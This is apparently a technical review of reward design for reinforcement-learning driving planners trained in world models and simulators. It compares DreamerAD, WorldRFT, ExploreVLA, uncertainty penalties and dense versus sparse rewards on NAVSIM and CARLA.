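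The score is still a valid test of whether the policy exploited errors in the learned copy of the rules, because training used the reward network's estimates and the final evaluation used the exact rules on scenes outside the training set. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit those errors, its EPDMS should have stayed flat or fallen. It rose by 2.6 points, so the copy was accurate enough for training to improve the actual score.

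Comparisons with other planners are fair only if those planners also had access to the metric, as many did. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes ReCogDrive and NoRD, which use PDMS as a reward; GTRS-Dense, which learns from the metric's scores; and TOAD, which searches while driving for paths with a high predicted PDMS. Epona learned only from recordings, so part of DreamerAD's lead over it comes from training with information about how the test is scored.

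The benefit of a learned copy is also unclear when NAVSIM's own scorer is available, because that scorer can grade any path in a training scene exactly. In Yan and colleagues' results, ReCogDrive gained 4.3 points of PDMS by training on those exact scores, compared with 2.5 for DreamerAD, although the two policies differ in other ways. The exact scorer needs labelled vehicles and maps, so a learned copy would be more useful on recordings that lack them. The good result with a fifth of the labels suggests this might work.

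A reward can also include criteria that the metric leaves out. *DriveReward* (2026) tests a version of PDMS that adds predicted scores for following the navigation command and obeying the law.

### Staying near the human endpoint

DreamerAD guards against exploitation by not running the video model on unfamiliar driving. It uses a library path only if the path ends within 10 metres of the human driver's endpoint along the road and within 5 metres to the side, with a final heading within 20 degrees of the human driver's. The reason given in *DreamerAD* is that models trained on near-expert driving hallucinate when a path strays far from it. AD-R1 instead retrained its world model on synthetic failures.

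During reinforcement learning, the policy proposes a path. The training program then samples a group of the scene's selected library paths, favouring those close to the proposal, and GRPO moves the policy towards the ones with high rewards. If the proposal lies outside the permitted range, the nearest candidates are at the edge of the range, so training tends to pull the policy back. The range applies only in training, because on the road there is no human endpoint to compare with, and there the policy can propose any path.

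The limits are much wider than NegWAM's, which keep a path within an average of one metre of the human's. Five metres to the side leaves room for a lane change and, in many streets, for mounting the kerb. The ten-metre limit along the road, however, rules out hard braking where the human driver kept speed. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 14 metres, 42 metres short of the human, so the filter removes this emergency stop from the candidates. Even gentle braking, at a steady rate just above 1.25 m/s², ends more than 10 metres short after four seconds.

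The filter also removes some of the most instructive mistakes. Suppose the human driver made the emergency stop because a pedestrian stepped out. A plan that keeps its speed ends 42 metres too far ahead, so the filter excludes it from training. The policy can't be rewarded for a forecast in which the pedestrian vanishes, but it also never gets a penalty for failing to brake. It has to learn to brake from the imitation loss, which DreamerAD keeps during reinforcement learning. Similarly, if the human turned right at a junction, the 20-degree limit excludes driving straight on.

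The policy can still learn to slow down a little more, move over or adjust its line through a bend. At low speeds it can also learn to stop. In examples from *DreamerAD*, the original policy runs into stationary vehicles and the refined policy stops behind them. The policy cannot discover a manoeuvre very different from the human's in that scene, even if it would have been safer.

DreamerAD does not report how forecast errors grow with distance, or what happens with wider or narrower limits. The nearest evidence is a comparison with two methods that sample paths without using the library. The policy scored 87.7 with sampling from the library, 86.6 with WorldRFT's method, which adds random noise to the points of the policy's path, and 87.0 with Flow-GRPO, which adds the noise while the policy is generating its path.

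*DreamerAD* attributes the result to jagged noisy paths, which make the video model hallucinate more. Even small errors make a path jagged. If each half-second movement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the implied acceleration varies by about 1.1 m/s² from one step to the next. But library sampling provides paths that are both smooth and near the human endpoint, so the comparison cannot separate the two benefits.

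### Results on both versions of NAVSIM

| Subscore | Version 2: Epona | Version 2: DreamerAD | Version 1: Epona | Version 1: DreamerAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Drivable area | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| Time to collision | 96.3 | 97.4 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Progress | 88.6 | 87.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Total (EPDMS or PDMS) | 85.1 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 88.7 |

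In version 2, the collision subscore rises by 0.9 points and progress falls by 0.8, which *DreamerAD* describes as a deliberate trade of speed for safety. In version 1, however, the collision subscore barely changes and progress rises by 2.7 points. DreamerAD's collision subscore is 98.0 in both versions, so the disagreement comes from the baseline, Epona. Epona's version 1 figures are those published by Zhang and colleagues, while its version 2 figures may come from a different training run. The most reliable gain is in staying on the road, which improves clearly in both versions.

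Published EPDMS scores are not always comparable because both an original and a corrected version of the scoring code are in use. The correction changed how the filter for human rule-breaking works, and it can change a score by more than DreamerAD's whole gain. For example, the planner in *CLOVER* (2026) scores 87.2 with the original code and 90.4 with the corrected code. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists which published scores use which code. By that list, DreamerAD's comparison table mixes the two, so its claim to the best result at the time is uncertain.

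*ReDrive* (2026) reports a score of 87.7 for DreamerAD and 89.3 for a planner called Latent-WAM. Their subscores differ by at most 0.2 points except on extended comfort, which checks whether plans made at successive moments fit together smoothly. DreamerAD scores 72.4 on that check and Latent-WAM 87.3. Extended comfort makes up an eighth of the weighted average, so this difference is enough to explain the gap in the totals. Extended comfort is also the only EPDMS check that DreamerAD's reward leaves out, probably because the scorer cannot compute it from a single path. DreamerAD's score on it rose from 67.8 during training but is still by far the policy's weakest subscore.

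The ablation differences of 0.7 points could reflect chance variation between training runs, which differs widely between methods. TransFuser's runs were up to 1.1 points apart, while three runs of *CLOVER* differed by less than 0.02. For DreamerAD, changing the number of sampling steps or the amount of reward data moved the score by at most 0.3 points, which suggests that chance variation is small and that the stepwise rewards did help.

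Even so, every reduced version of DreamerAD beat the starting policy by at least 1.3 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on any single component. Some of it may not come from rewards, because the imitation loss stays active and gives the policy more practice at copying the human path. DreamerAD's ablations don't control for this, although Zhang and colleagues did in their tests of NegWAM.

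### WorldRFT's collision reward

WorldRFT, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, also combines a latent world model with GRPO. Its much simpler reward is −1 at each half-second point where the car's box overlaps another road user's, and 0 elsewhere. GRPO compares the ten sampled paths point by point. The policy stores a path as a series of movements, each of which shifts all later points, so the advantage for a movement adds up the results from that point onwards. A collision at the fifth point counts against the first five movements but not the last three, which gives the policy more information about timing than DreamerAD's single advantage per path.

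The reward almost certainly uses recorded outcomes. It needs the future positions of other road users, and *WorldRFT* does not state where these come from. The world model predicts only latent features, and no component of the system turns those features into vehicle positions. An image-labelling model draws boxes around objects, but only in the current camera images and only to help train the encoder. The nuScenes data set, however, includes 3D boxes that people have marked around every nearby road user. WorldRFT's world model therefore improves how the policy represents a scene but almost certainly does not determine whether the car crashed.

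A collision reward can use predicted road users instead. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents AgentWorld, which decodes the future paths of nearby road users from the model's internal features. Its reward penalizes collisions with them, small clearances and short times to collision. The features come from the network being trained, so the policy could in principle raise its reward by changing where it predicts other cars will be, without driving more safely, whereas WorldRFT's policy cannot affect the recorded boxes.

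The abstract of *WorldRFT* reports a fall in collisions on nuScenes from 0.30% to 0.05%, but the 0.30% belongs to LAW, an older system with a different design. WorldRFT without reinforcement learning had a rate of 0.15%, so the collision reward accounts for the drop from 0.15% to 0.05%. Both figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds. For three-second plans alone, the rate fell from 0.23% to 0.16%, or from roughly 14 collisions to 10 in a validation set of about 6,000 moments.

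If sampled paths collided as often as the final plans, in 0.15% of cases, only about 1.5% of groups of ten would contain a collision. But WorldRFT adds random noise to its samples, and an extra loss term keeps this noise from shrinking, so the sampled paths probably collide more often than that.

Supervised training on the same safety objective gave a collision rate of 0.10%, compared with 0.05% for reinforcement learning. The rate was 0.08% with groups of five and 0.07% with groups of 15, which suggests differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point may be due to chance. On NAVSIM, the collision reward raised WorldRFT's PDMS from 87.0 to 87.8 and its collision subscore from 97.5 to 97.8.

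## ExploreVLA and the use of a world model's uncertainty

A world model can estimate the uncertainty of each forecast it makes. Some methods penalise or discard rollouts with high uncertainty, so that the policy is not rewarded for forecasts that are probably wrong. ExploreVLA, a driving system that Bosch published in April 2026, rewards high uncertainty instead, because high uncertainty can indicate a useful manoeuvre that is missing from the training recordings.

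### Penalties for uncertain forecasts

The cautious approach goes back to MOReL and MOPO, both from May 2020. They address offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains on a fixed set of recordings. The policy never collects new data that could correct the world model's errors.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. The predictions of such models tend to be close together in situations that the recordings cover well and further apart in others. For each state and action, MOReL takes the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops and the policy receives a large penalty.

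Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the model's one-step error is at most $\alpha$ wherever MOReL lets a rollout continue. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a policy's value in the penalised model can then exceed its real value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

plus a term for errors in the starting states. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.01$ this is $1.8R$, when the highest possible value is $10R$. In simulated walking tasks, training without the penalty could quickly get worse after a few hundred updates, while MOReL improved steadily.

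Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the uncertainty from the reward instead of stopping the rollout:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose a bold plan has a predicted reward of 25 and an uncertainty of 3, and a familiar plan has 20 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ the bold plan scores higher, at 22 against 19.5, but with $\lambda=5$ the familiar plan does, at 17.5 against 10.

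Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's real value is at least its penalised value, provided that $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough. The proof does not cover their practical estimate of $u$, which is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. Adding the penalty still improved the score in 11 of 12 standard tests, but in the twelfth it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7.

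These gains may not come only from protection against model errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that methods of this kind fail on most test environments even when they use the true dynamics, which leave no errors to penalise. Something besides forecast error must therefore cause these failures.

Caution can also reduce reward. In a robot experiment from *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns but lowered the imagined task reward. DreamerAD applies a simpler form of the same caution by limiting where a path may end, based on distance from the human path instead of an uncertainty estimate.

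### Exploring and filtering in CARLA

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts MOReL with older methods such as E³ and R-Max, which steer the policy towards uncertain situations. Seeking uncertainty makes sense if the policy can act in the real environment or a programmed simulator, because each visit produces data that can correct the model. In *InDRiVE*, for example, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used disagreement between predictors as the only reward during 500,000 steps of pretraining in CARLA, while the world model kept learning from whatever the car encountered.

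Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, use disagreement both to guide exploration and to filter rollouts. They add five small networks to DreamerV3, a general method that trains a policy inside a learned world model. Each network $f_k$ predicts the compressed features of the next camera image, and the uncertainty is the variance of the five predictions:

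$$u(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big\|f_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2.$$

The exploration bonus is a multiple of $u$ added to the ordinary reward. It shrinks as the networks learn about a situation and their predictions begin to agree.

The filter keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty $u$ for each step of the imagined rollouts. A step counts as risky if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step. The filter drops any rollout in which at least a quarter of the steps are risky, which means four or more in a 16-step rollout. Each step has its own statistics because uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer. Using a single mean and standard deviation for all steps gave worse results.

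The threshold is relative, so the filter removes rollouts that are unusually uncertain compared with others at the same depth. If the world model is equally poor everywhere, the filter will remove few rollouts.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a highway in CARLA after 100,000 training steps. The table also shows HarmonyDream, which had the highest reward among the earlier methods they compared.

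| Method | Episode reward | Distance | Crash intensity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 m | 2449 |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 m | 3128 |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 m | 3064 |

Exploration alone and filtering alone each beat DreamerV3, and the combination did best. The method made the policy better at earning its reward, but crash intensity was 25% higher than DreamerV3's. The car also drove 28% further, so if crash intensity adds up impacts over an episode, the longer distance would account for the increase. In that case, the car became no safer per metre.

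### ExploreVLA's novelty bonus

*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) rewards uncertainty without collecting new driving data. A single network takes camera images, a text command and the car's motion, and outputs a four-second path. It also predicts a colour image and a depth image of the scene half a second ahead. Each image consists of small patches, called tokens, and the network represents each token with one of 8,192 codes.

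To score a path $\tau_i$, the network predicts the images that would follow from it. For each token $j$ it assigns a probability $p_{jk}$ to every code $k$. The uncertainty is the average entropy over the set $M$ of predicted tokens:

$$\mathcal H(\tau_i)=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\sum_{k=1}^{8192}p_{jk}\log p_{jk}.$$

(The printed formula omits the sum over $k$, but the text describes ordinary entropy.) A token contributes 0 if one code has all the probability, 0.69 if two codes are equally likely, and 9.0 if all of them are. Rescaling the average to between 0 and 1 gives the bonus $b_i$, and the reward is

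$$R_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{PDMS}_i+\lambda b_i & \text{if } \mathrm{PDMS}_i>\delta,\\ \mathrm{PDMS}_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with PDMS on a scale of 0 to 1, $\lambda=0.5$ and a threshold of $\delta=0.9$. GRPO then compares the rewards of eight paths.

Suppose one path moves into the next lane to pass a parked van. It has a PDMS of 0.92 and a bonus of 0.29, so its reward is $0.92+0.5\times0.29=1.065$. Another path passes the van by mounting the kerb. It looks more unusual and has a bonus of 0.60, but its PDMS is 0 because it leaves the road. The gate removes the bonus, so the reward is 0 instead of 0.30. A routine path with a PDMS of 0.96 and a bonus of 0.04 has a reward of 0.98, so training reinforces the lane change more strongly even though its driving score is lower.

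Sheng and colleagues tested the bonus on 1,000 straight-driving scenes by changing the human path. Changing its direction moved the path by 2.15 metres and gave an average bonus of 0.29. Changing only its speed moved the path further, by 5.82 metres, but gave an average bonus of 0.04. They conclude that entropy measures novelty better than distance does, because a car that changes only its speed still follows nearly the same route.

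For safety, however, a change of speed can matter as much as a change of direction. Braking may determine whether a car hits a pedestrian, but this bonus gives the policy little reason to try it. The short forecast may be part of the reason. After half a second, a car that has begun to slow down has almost the same view as one that hasn't, while turning shifts the view. The predicted images also do not cover the last three and a half seconds of the plan.

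Entropy has another weakness as a measure of novelty, because it includes randomness that training cannot remove. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that earns such a reward by keeping a random display switched on, while learning nothing from it. A driving model may likewise still be uncertain about how leaves will move in the wind after seeing thousands of trees. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is a better measure here, because the models can all give similar probabilities for a random outcome.

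### How much the bonus added

Sheng and colleagues trained the policy with each part of the reward separately.

| Reward during reinforcement learning | PDMS on navtest |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 88.50 |
| PDMS | 90.19 |
| Novelty bonus | 88.53 |
| PDMS and novelty bonus | 90.36 |

The PDMS reward accounts for 1.69 of the 1.86 points gained. The bonus added 0.17, far less than the 1.1-point spread between TransFuser's training runs, and Sheng and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether the difference is real. Predicting images helped much more as a training task during imitation learning, where it raised PDMS from 86.2 to 88.5, than as a source of reward.

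With the bonus as the only reward, the score hardly changed. The collision subscore rose slightly, from 98.74 to 98.76, although a policy that had learned to seek novelty regardless of safety should have crashed more. Perhaps the bonus had little effect on the policy because training used a low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The choice of threshold made little difference either. PDMS was 90.25 with a threshold of 0, 90.21 with 0.3, 90.22 with 0.6 and 90.36 with 0.9. Sheng and colleagues explain that about 99% of sampled paths already scored above 0.6, so the lower thresholds excluded almost nothing. (This presumably refers to training scenes, because on the test set nearly 4% of the imitation-trained policy's paths left the road and scored zero.)

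ExploreVLA says the 0.9 threshold gave the best result because it begins to separate safe novelty from unsafe novelty, but the PDMS formula doesn't support this explanation. A plan that comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision scores at most 7/12, or 0.58, and one that hits a traffic cone scores at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 therefore already excludes every plan that fails a safety check from the bonus. Raising it to 0.9 only excludes plans that are uncomfortable or cover less than 76% of the reference progress. Even a threshold of 0 excludes plans that leave the road or hit a vehicle. The gate was barely tested, because no run combined the PDMS reward with an ungated bonus.

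ExploreVLA's best published PDMS, 93.7, comes from choosing the best of six plans per scene, while a single plan scores 90.4. In HUGSIM, its scores on scenes from four data sets average 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser. Sheng and colleagues did not use HUGSIM to test a version trained without the exploration bonus, so these results do not show whether the bonus helped.

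### A safety score from outside the world model

Rewarding uncertainty is tolerable in ExploreVLA because NAVSIM's scorer, not the world model, checks whether plans are safe. The scorer computes PDMS, so if the predicted image leaves out a pedestrian the plan would hit, the scorer still registers the collision and the plan scores zero.

The gate also limits the harm from a bad entropy estimate. Since only plans that pass the gate can have a reward above $\delta$, and they always do, the bonus can reorder those plans but can't rank a plan that crashes above any of them.

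The scorer also misses some dangers, and unusual manoeuvres are more likely to involve them. NAVSIM does not count collisions in which the car is hit from behind, so a plan that cuts sharply in front of a van could pass the gate and earn a bonus for novelty.

If the same world model were used to measure novelty and predict safety, the bonus would favour the plans whose safety forecasts are least reliable. Suppose 10% of unfamiliar plans end in a collision and the model fails to predict half of these collisions. Suppose also that 2% of familiar plans end in a collision and the model fails to predict a tenth of them. Assuming no false alarms, 5.3% of the unfamiliar plans that pass as safe would crash, compared with 0.2% of the familiar ones. The bonus would push the policy towards the more dangerous group, and the gate couldn't prevent this because it would rely on the same false forecasts.

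In CARLA, the policy could then drive such a plan and crash, which would provide data to correct the model's forecast. Offline training can't make this correction because the recordings contain no images of what would have followed from a path nobody drove. The error would therefore remain, and the policy might keep receiving the bonus.

### Errors with low uncertainty

Penalties, filters and bonuses all rely on uncertainty being high where the forecast is poor, which fails under optimistic bias. In the earlier example of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the model predicted a 0.11% chance of meeting the pedestrian when the true chance was 10%. The entropy of the model's forecast is below 0.01, compared with 0.33 for the correct one.

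An ensemble would not help, because all its members would learn the same 0.11% from the same recordings. MOReL would not stop the rollout, the filter in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* would keep it, and an entropy bonus would treat the plan as familiar.

Even when a model's uncertainty is higher for worse forecasts, it can greatly understate the error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the walking-robot model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses a penalty like MOPO's. Over 100 steps, the disagreement between the model's five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the forecast error. But the true value fell within one standard deviation of the forecast only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%.

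One cause is that the five predictors share most of their network. The published code also feeds all of them the same average prediction at every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the figure rose to 33%. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but not for one whose shortfall grows as the rollout gets longer. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

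Uncertainty can also be high in places that have little to do with danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a flat arena with fixed and moving obstacles. A planner used a learned model to choose between candidate paths, and Wang ran 200 episodes for each setting.

| Penalty in the planner | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Disagreement between models | 34% |
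| Collision risk from a network trained on past collisions | 14% |
| Small predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34% could be chance, but the disagreement penalty clearly did not bring the reductions that the other two did. Wang found a correlation below 0.15 between disagreement and closeness to a collision. A model may predict very accurately in a narrow gap beside a wall and poorly in an open area with little training data, so the penalty can steer the robot towards the wall. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings, as a car in traffic does. The network trained on past collisions resembles DreamerAD's reward network, which also learned from labelled collisions.

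## Dense and sparse rewards compared in programmed simulators

Programmed simulators such as CARLA detect collisions directly, so forecasting errors can't distort the reward. They therefore allow a cleaner comparison of dense and sparse rewards than a world model learned from driving footage does. A dense reward can still go wrong in these simulators if its formula favours something other than good driving.

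In experiments from 2025 and 2026, policies trained with only a sparse reward for success almost never learned to drive, while some dense rewards produced cars that waited at green lights. Frequent rewards for progress worked well when collisions simply ended the drive.

### A dense-reward teacher and a sparse-reward student

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, used a dense reward to train a world model but not the final policy. They trained a teacher and a student in CARLA using DreamerV3, whose world model learns from the agent's own driving. Both agents see the same labelled overhead image of the road, and only their rewards differ.

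In lane following, the teacher's reward includes penalties for distance from the lane centre, heading errors, stalling, crossing lane markings and collisions. It also includes rewards for progress and a speed near 20 km/h, and a bonus of 200 for reaching the goal. The student gets 1 if it comes within two metres of the goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise.

The student's world model learns partly by imitating the teacher's. For the same images and actions, an extra loss pulls its internal state towards that of the frozen teacher:

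$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\lambda_1\,\big\|h_t^{S}-h_t^{T}\big\|^2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t^{T}\,\|\,q_t^{S}\big)\Big).$$

$h_t$ is the deterministic part of the internal state, $q_t$ is the probability distribution of its random part, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The superscripts mark student and teacher. A similar term matches their predictions of the next state. The teacher's world model had to predict the dense reward, so its internal state probably represents lane position and heading clearly. The student can learn this representation, though it never copies the teacher's actions or estimates of future reward.

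The student's policy trains on sparse, imagined rewards, which its own world model predicts. Each imagined rollout lasts 1.5 seconds, while a drive can last 100 seconds. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends, so a distant goal can influence the policy.

Khanzada and Kwon trained each version from three random seeds. Their comparison includes hindsight experience replay, which relabels a place the car reached as the goal, so failed drives also supply examples of success.

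| Training for lane following | Success on training routes | Success on unseen routes | Collisions per km on unseen routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward (the teacher) | 69.5% | 40.3% | 10.0 |
| Sparse reward | 0.0% | 1.2% | 22.9 |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 16.9 |
| Sparse reward with the teacher's dynamics | 92.5% | 49.5% | 9.7 |
| Sparse reward with both | 0.0% | 1.7% | 17.3 |

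On unseen routes, the student's success rate was 9.2 percentage points higher than the teacher's, a relative gain of about 23%. Training on the sparse reward alone almost never produced a successful drive, which supports the usual argument for dense rewards.

The second task was to overtake a slower car and return to the lane. The student succeeded on 6.2% of unseen routes and the teacher on 0.2%. The student still failed 94% of the time, and its success rate was 27 times the teacher's mainly because the teacher almost always failed.

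On the training routes, both agents reached the goal in more than 93% of episodes, but the teacher completed an overtake in only 71%, compared with 93% for the student. The teacher therefore reached the goal without completing one in at least 24% of episodes. Its reward gave points for progress, speed and staying in lane, so the teacher could collect a lot of reward without overtaking.

It is less clear that the sparse reward caused the student's advantage on unseen routes. The student had a full round of training on top of the teacher's, and it was not compared with an agent that inherited the teacher's dynamics but kept the dense reward. Such an agent might have improved too. Hindsight replay gives better evidence, because an agent trained with it and no teacher succeeded more often than the dense-reward teacher, although it also collided more often.

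These cars also drove badly. The lane-following routes had no other traffic, yet the best agent hit something about every 100 metres on unseen roads. Its ten possible actions combined five steering angles with two throttle settings, so it could coast but not brake.

### Training without a collision penalty

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) removed the collision penalty to test whether a dense reward could teach a car to avoid danger without it. Their reward comes from models that relate images to language. One of these, CLIP, scores how well a view from above matches the sentences "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road".

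When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal in the front camera image, a larger model describes the danger. CLIP then scores how well the image matches this description. The system uses these models only in training, so they don't slow down the finished policy.

The combined score, rescaled to a number $R$ between 0 and 1, sets a target speed of $R\,v_{\max}$. The reward includes the factor

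$$f_{\mathrm{speed}}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|v-R\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed. Three other factors, for lane position, heading and stability, multiply this one. Suppose the top speed is 40 km/h and the car is doing 30. On a clear road with $R=0.8$, the target is 32 km/h and the speed factor is 0.95. If a cyclist appears ahead and $R$ falls to 0.2, the target drops to 8 km/h and the factor to 0.45. Braking to 10 km/h restores it to 0.95, so the reward favours slowing down before any contact.

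In the test without penalties, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle had no consequence. Hitting a vehicle carried no explicit penalty but still ended the episode, which left a strong incentive to avoid vehicles. If a policy earns 0.8 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, ending the episode forfeits future rewards worth about 80.

Collisions with pedestrians and riders are the cleaner test. DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 of these collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL, an earlier system from the same group that uses only fixed sentences. ChatScene-PPO, whose hand-written reward favours smooth driving, had 556. The standard deviation across DriveVLM-RL's three runs was 176, so the ranking is uncertain. At the end of training, 27% of DriveVLM-RL's episodes still included at least one such collision. The dense reward may have made the policy somewhat more cautious, but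 not enough to replace a collision penalty.

Huang and colleagues then tested each policy on ten routes, with three training runs per method. The table also includes TIRL-SAC, a policy trained with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Collisions per kilometre come from dividing the two preceding columns, using unrounded values where the results allow.

| Policy | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Distance per episode | Collisions per km | Mean impact speed |
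|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 150 m | 1.3 | 0.69 km/h |
| VLM-RL, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.13 | 136 m | 1.0 | 4.59 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO, no penalty | 0.47 | 0.53 | 138 m | 3.9 | 3.91 km/h |
| TIRL-SAC, collision penalty only | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.5 m | about 45 | 0.29 km/h |

TIRL-SAC had the fewest collisions per episode, but it drove only a metre and a half on average and never reached a destination. Its reward was highest if the car never moved, and the policy learned to stay almost still. Dividing collisions by distance driven reveals the problem, though the resulting rate is unreliable with so little driving.

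A collision count also doesn't measure severity. VLM-RL collided slightly less often than DriveVLM-RL, but its collision speed was 4.59 km/h, compared with 0.69 km/h for DriveVLM-RL, which had usually slowed almost to a stop before contact. For the same two vehicles, an impact at the higher speed has about 44 times the energy.

However, DriveVLM-RL had only about six collisions and VLM-RL about four in thirty drives each, too few to rank them by collision frequency. The average impact speeds come from these same few collisions, and both are no faster than walking pace. The spread of the results implies that one of DriveVLM-RL's three runs had no collisions, and it was apparently counted as an impact speed of zero. Without that run, the average would be about 1.0 km/h, still well below VLM-RL's.

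DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 17 of 30 drives (57%) with its normal collision penalty and on 15 without it, so the penalty made little measurable difference in this test.

A dense reward wasn't enough to produce driving either. A car trained with VLM-RM, a method from robotics that turns CLIP's scores into a continuous reward, travelled 3.6 metres per episode and never succeeded. Like TIRL-SAC, VLM-RM gave the car too little incentive to move. Immobility is therefore a poor argument against sparse rewards in general, because a sparse reward can still give the car a reason to move, as Khanzada and Kwon's did by requiring it to reach the goal.

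In one ablation, Huang and colleagues had the larger model describe every frame, not just those with a pedestrian or rider, and the success rate fell from 57% to 30%. They attribute the drop to false warnings on clear roads and delays in labelling. The result comes from a single training run, but it fits the earlier argument that errors in a dense reward do the most damage where there is nothing useful to learn.

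The benefit also shrank in four towns that the policies had not trained in, where DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 5.8% of drives and ChatScene-PPO on 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL again collided at lower speeds, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h.

### Route completion as the main reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a different problem with dense rewards, which appeared only when they increased the data per update. They started from Roach, a widely used CARLA planner whose reward adds up terms for matching a target speed, position and heading that a rule-based program computes.

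The program's target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red much longer than they stay green, so some policies learned to sit through a green light and collect more reward at the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light. Potential-based shaping would have ruled out this incentive to wait.

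CaRL pays mainly for completing the route. At each step its reward is

$$r_t=\mathrm{RC}_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T,$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for faults such as speeding. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode, and $T$ subtracts a further 1 for collisions and red lights. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, however long the car takes, so the policy gains nothing by waiting.

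Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on each reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO adapts. PPO divides its data into mini-batches and updates the network once for each. The table gives CARLA driving scores, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | 256 samples per mini-batch | 1,024 samples per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
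| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward worked better with small batches, as expected from the argument for dense rewards. With larger batches, it trained cars that stood still on many routes, because a stationary car in the correct lane still earned points for its position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more samples smooths the updates, which makes it harder for training to escape such a local optimum. Roach's reward also relies on an imperfect rule-based driver, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward's density from the effect of the quality of its guidance.

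Larger batches matter because they allow many simulators to collect data in parallel. The team trained for a week on eight graphics processors, increasing the number of samples from 10 million to 300 million, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22, and PlanT, an imitation-trained planner, scored 62. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with inside knowledge of CARLA's scenarios, scored highest, at 73.

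Think2Drive, which trains its policy inside a learned world model, scored only 7. Its code isn't public, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild it and guess several settings. The score is therefore weak evidence about world models in general.

CaRL's reward is dense for progress, because nearly every metre forward adds to it, but mostly sparse for safety, because a collision affects it only when it happens. One factor does lower the reward when a collision is close in time, which gives the policy some warning of near misses.

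A crash carries an explicit penalty of only 1 point, but it also ends the drive, so the car loses the points it would have earned afterwards. CaRL averaged 16.4 km/h in testing. At that speed, a car on a one-kilometre training route earns about 0.046 points per tenth of a second. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, the lost future progress is worth about 4.6 points, bringing the total loss to about 5.6. A beginner policy that averages 1 km/h would lose only about 1.3 points in total. The loss from a crash therefore grows as the policy improves, and a beginner has less reason to avoid risk by standing still.

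PPO's critic also helps with the sparse part of the reward, because its estimate of future reward can fall when the car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, before it hits anything. GRPO has no critic, so it might learn less well from an equally sparse reward.

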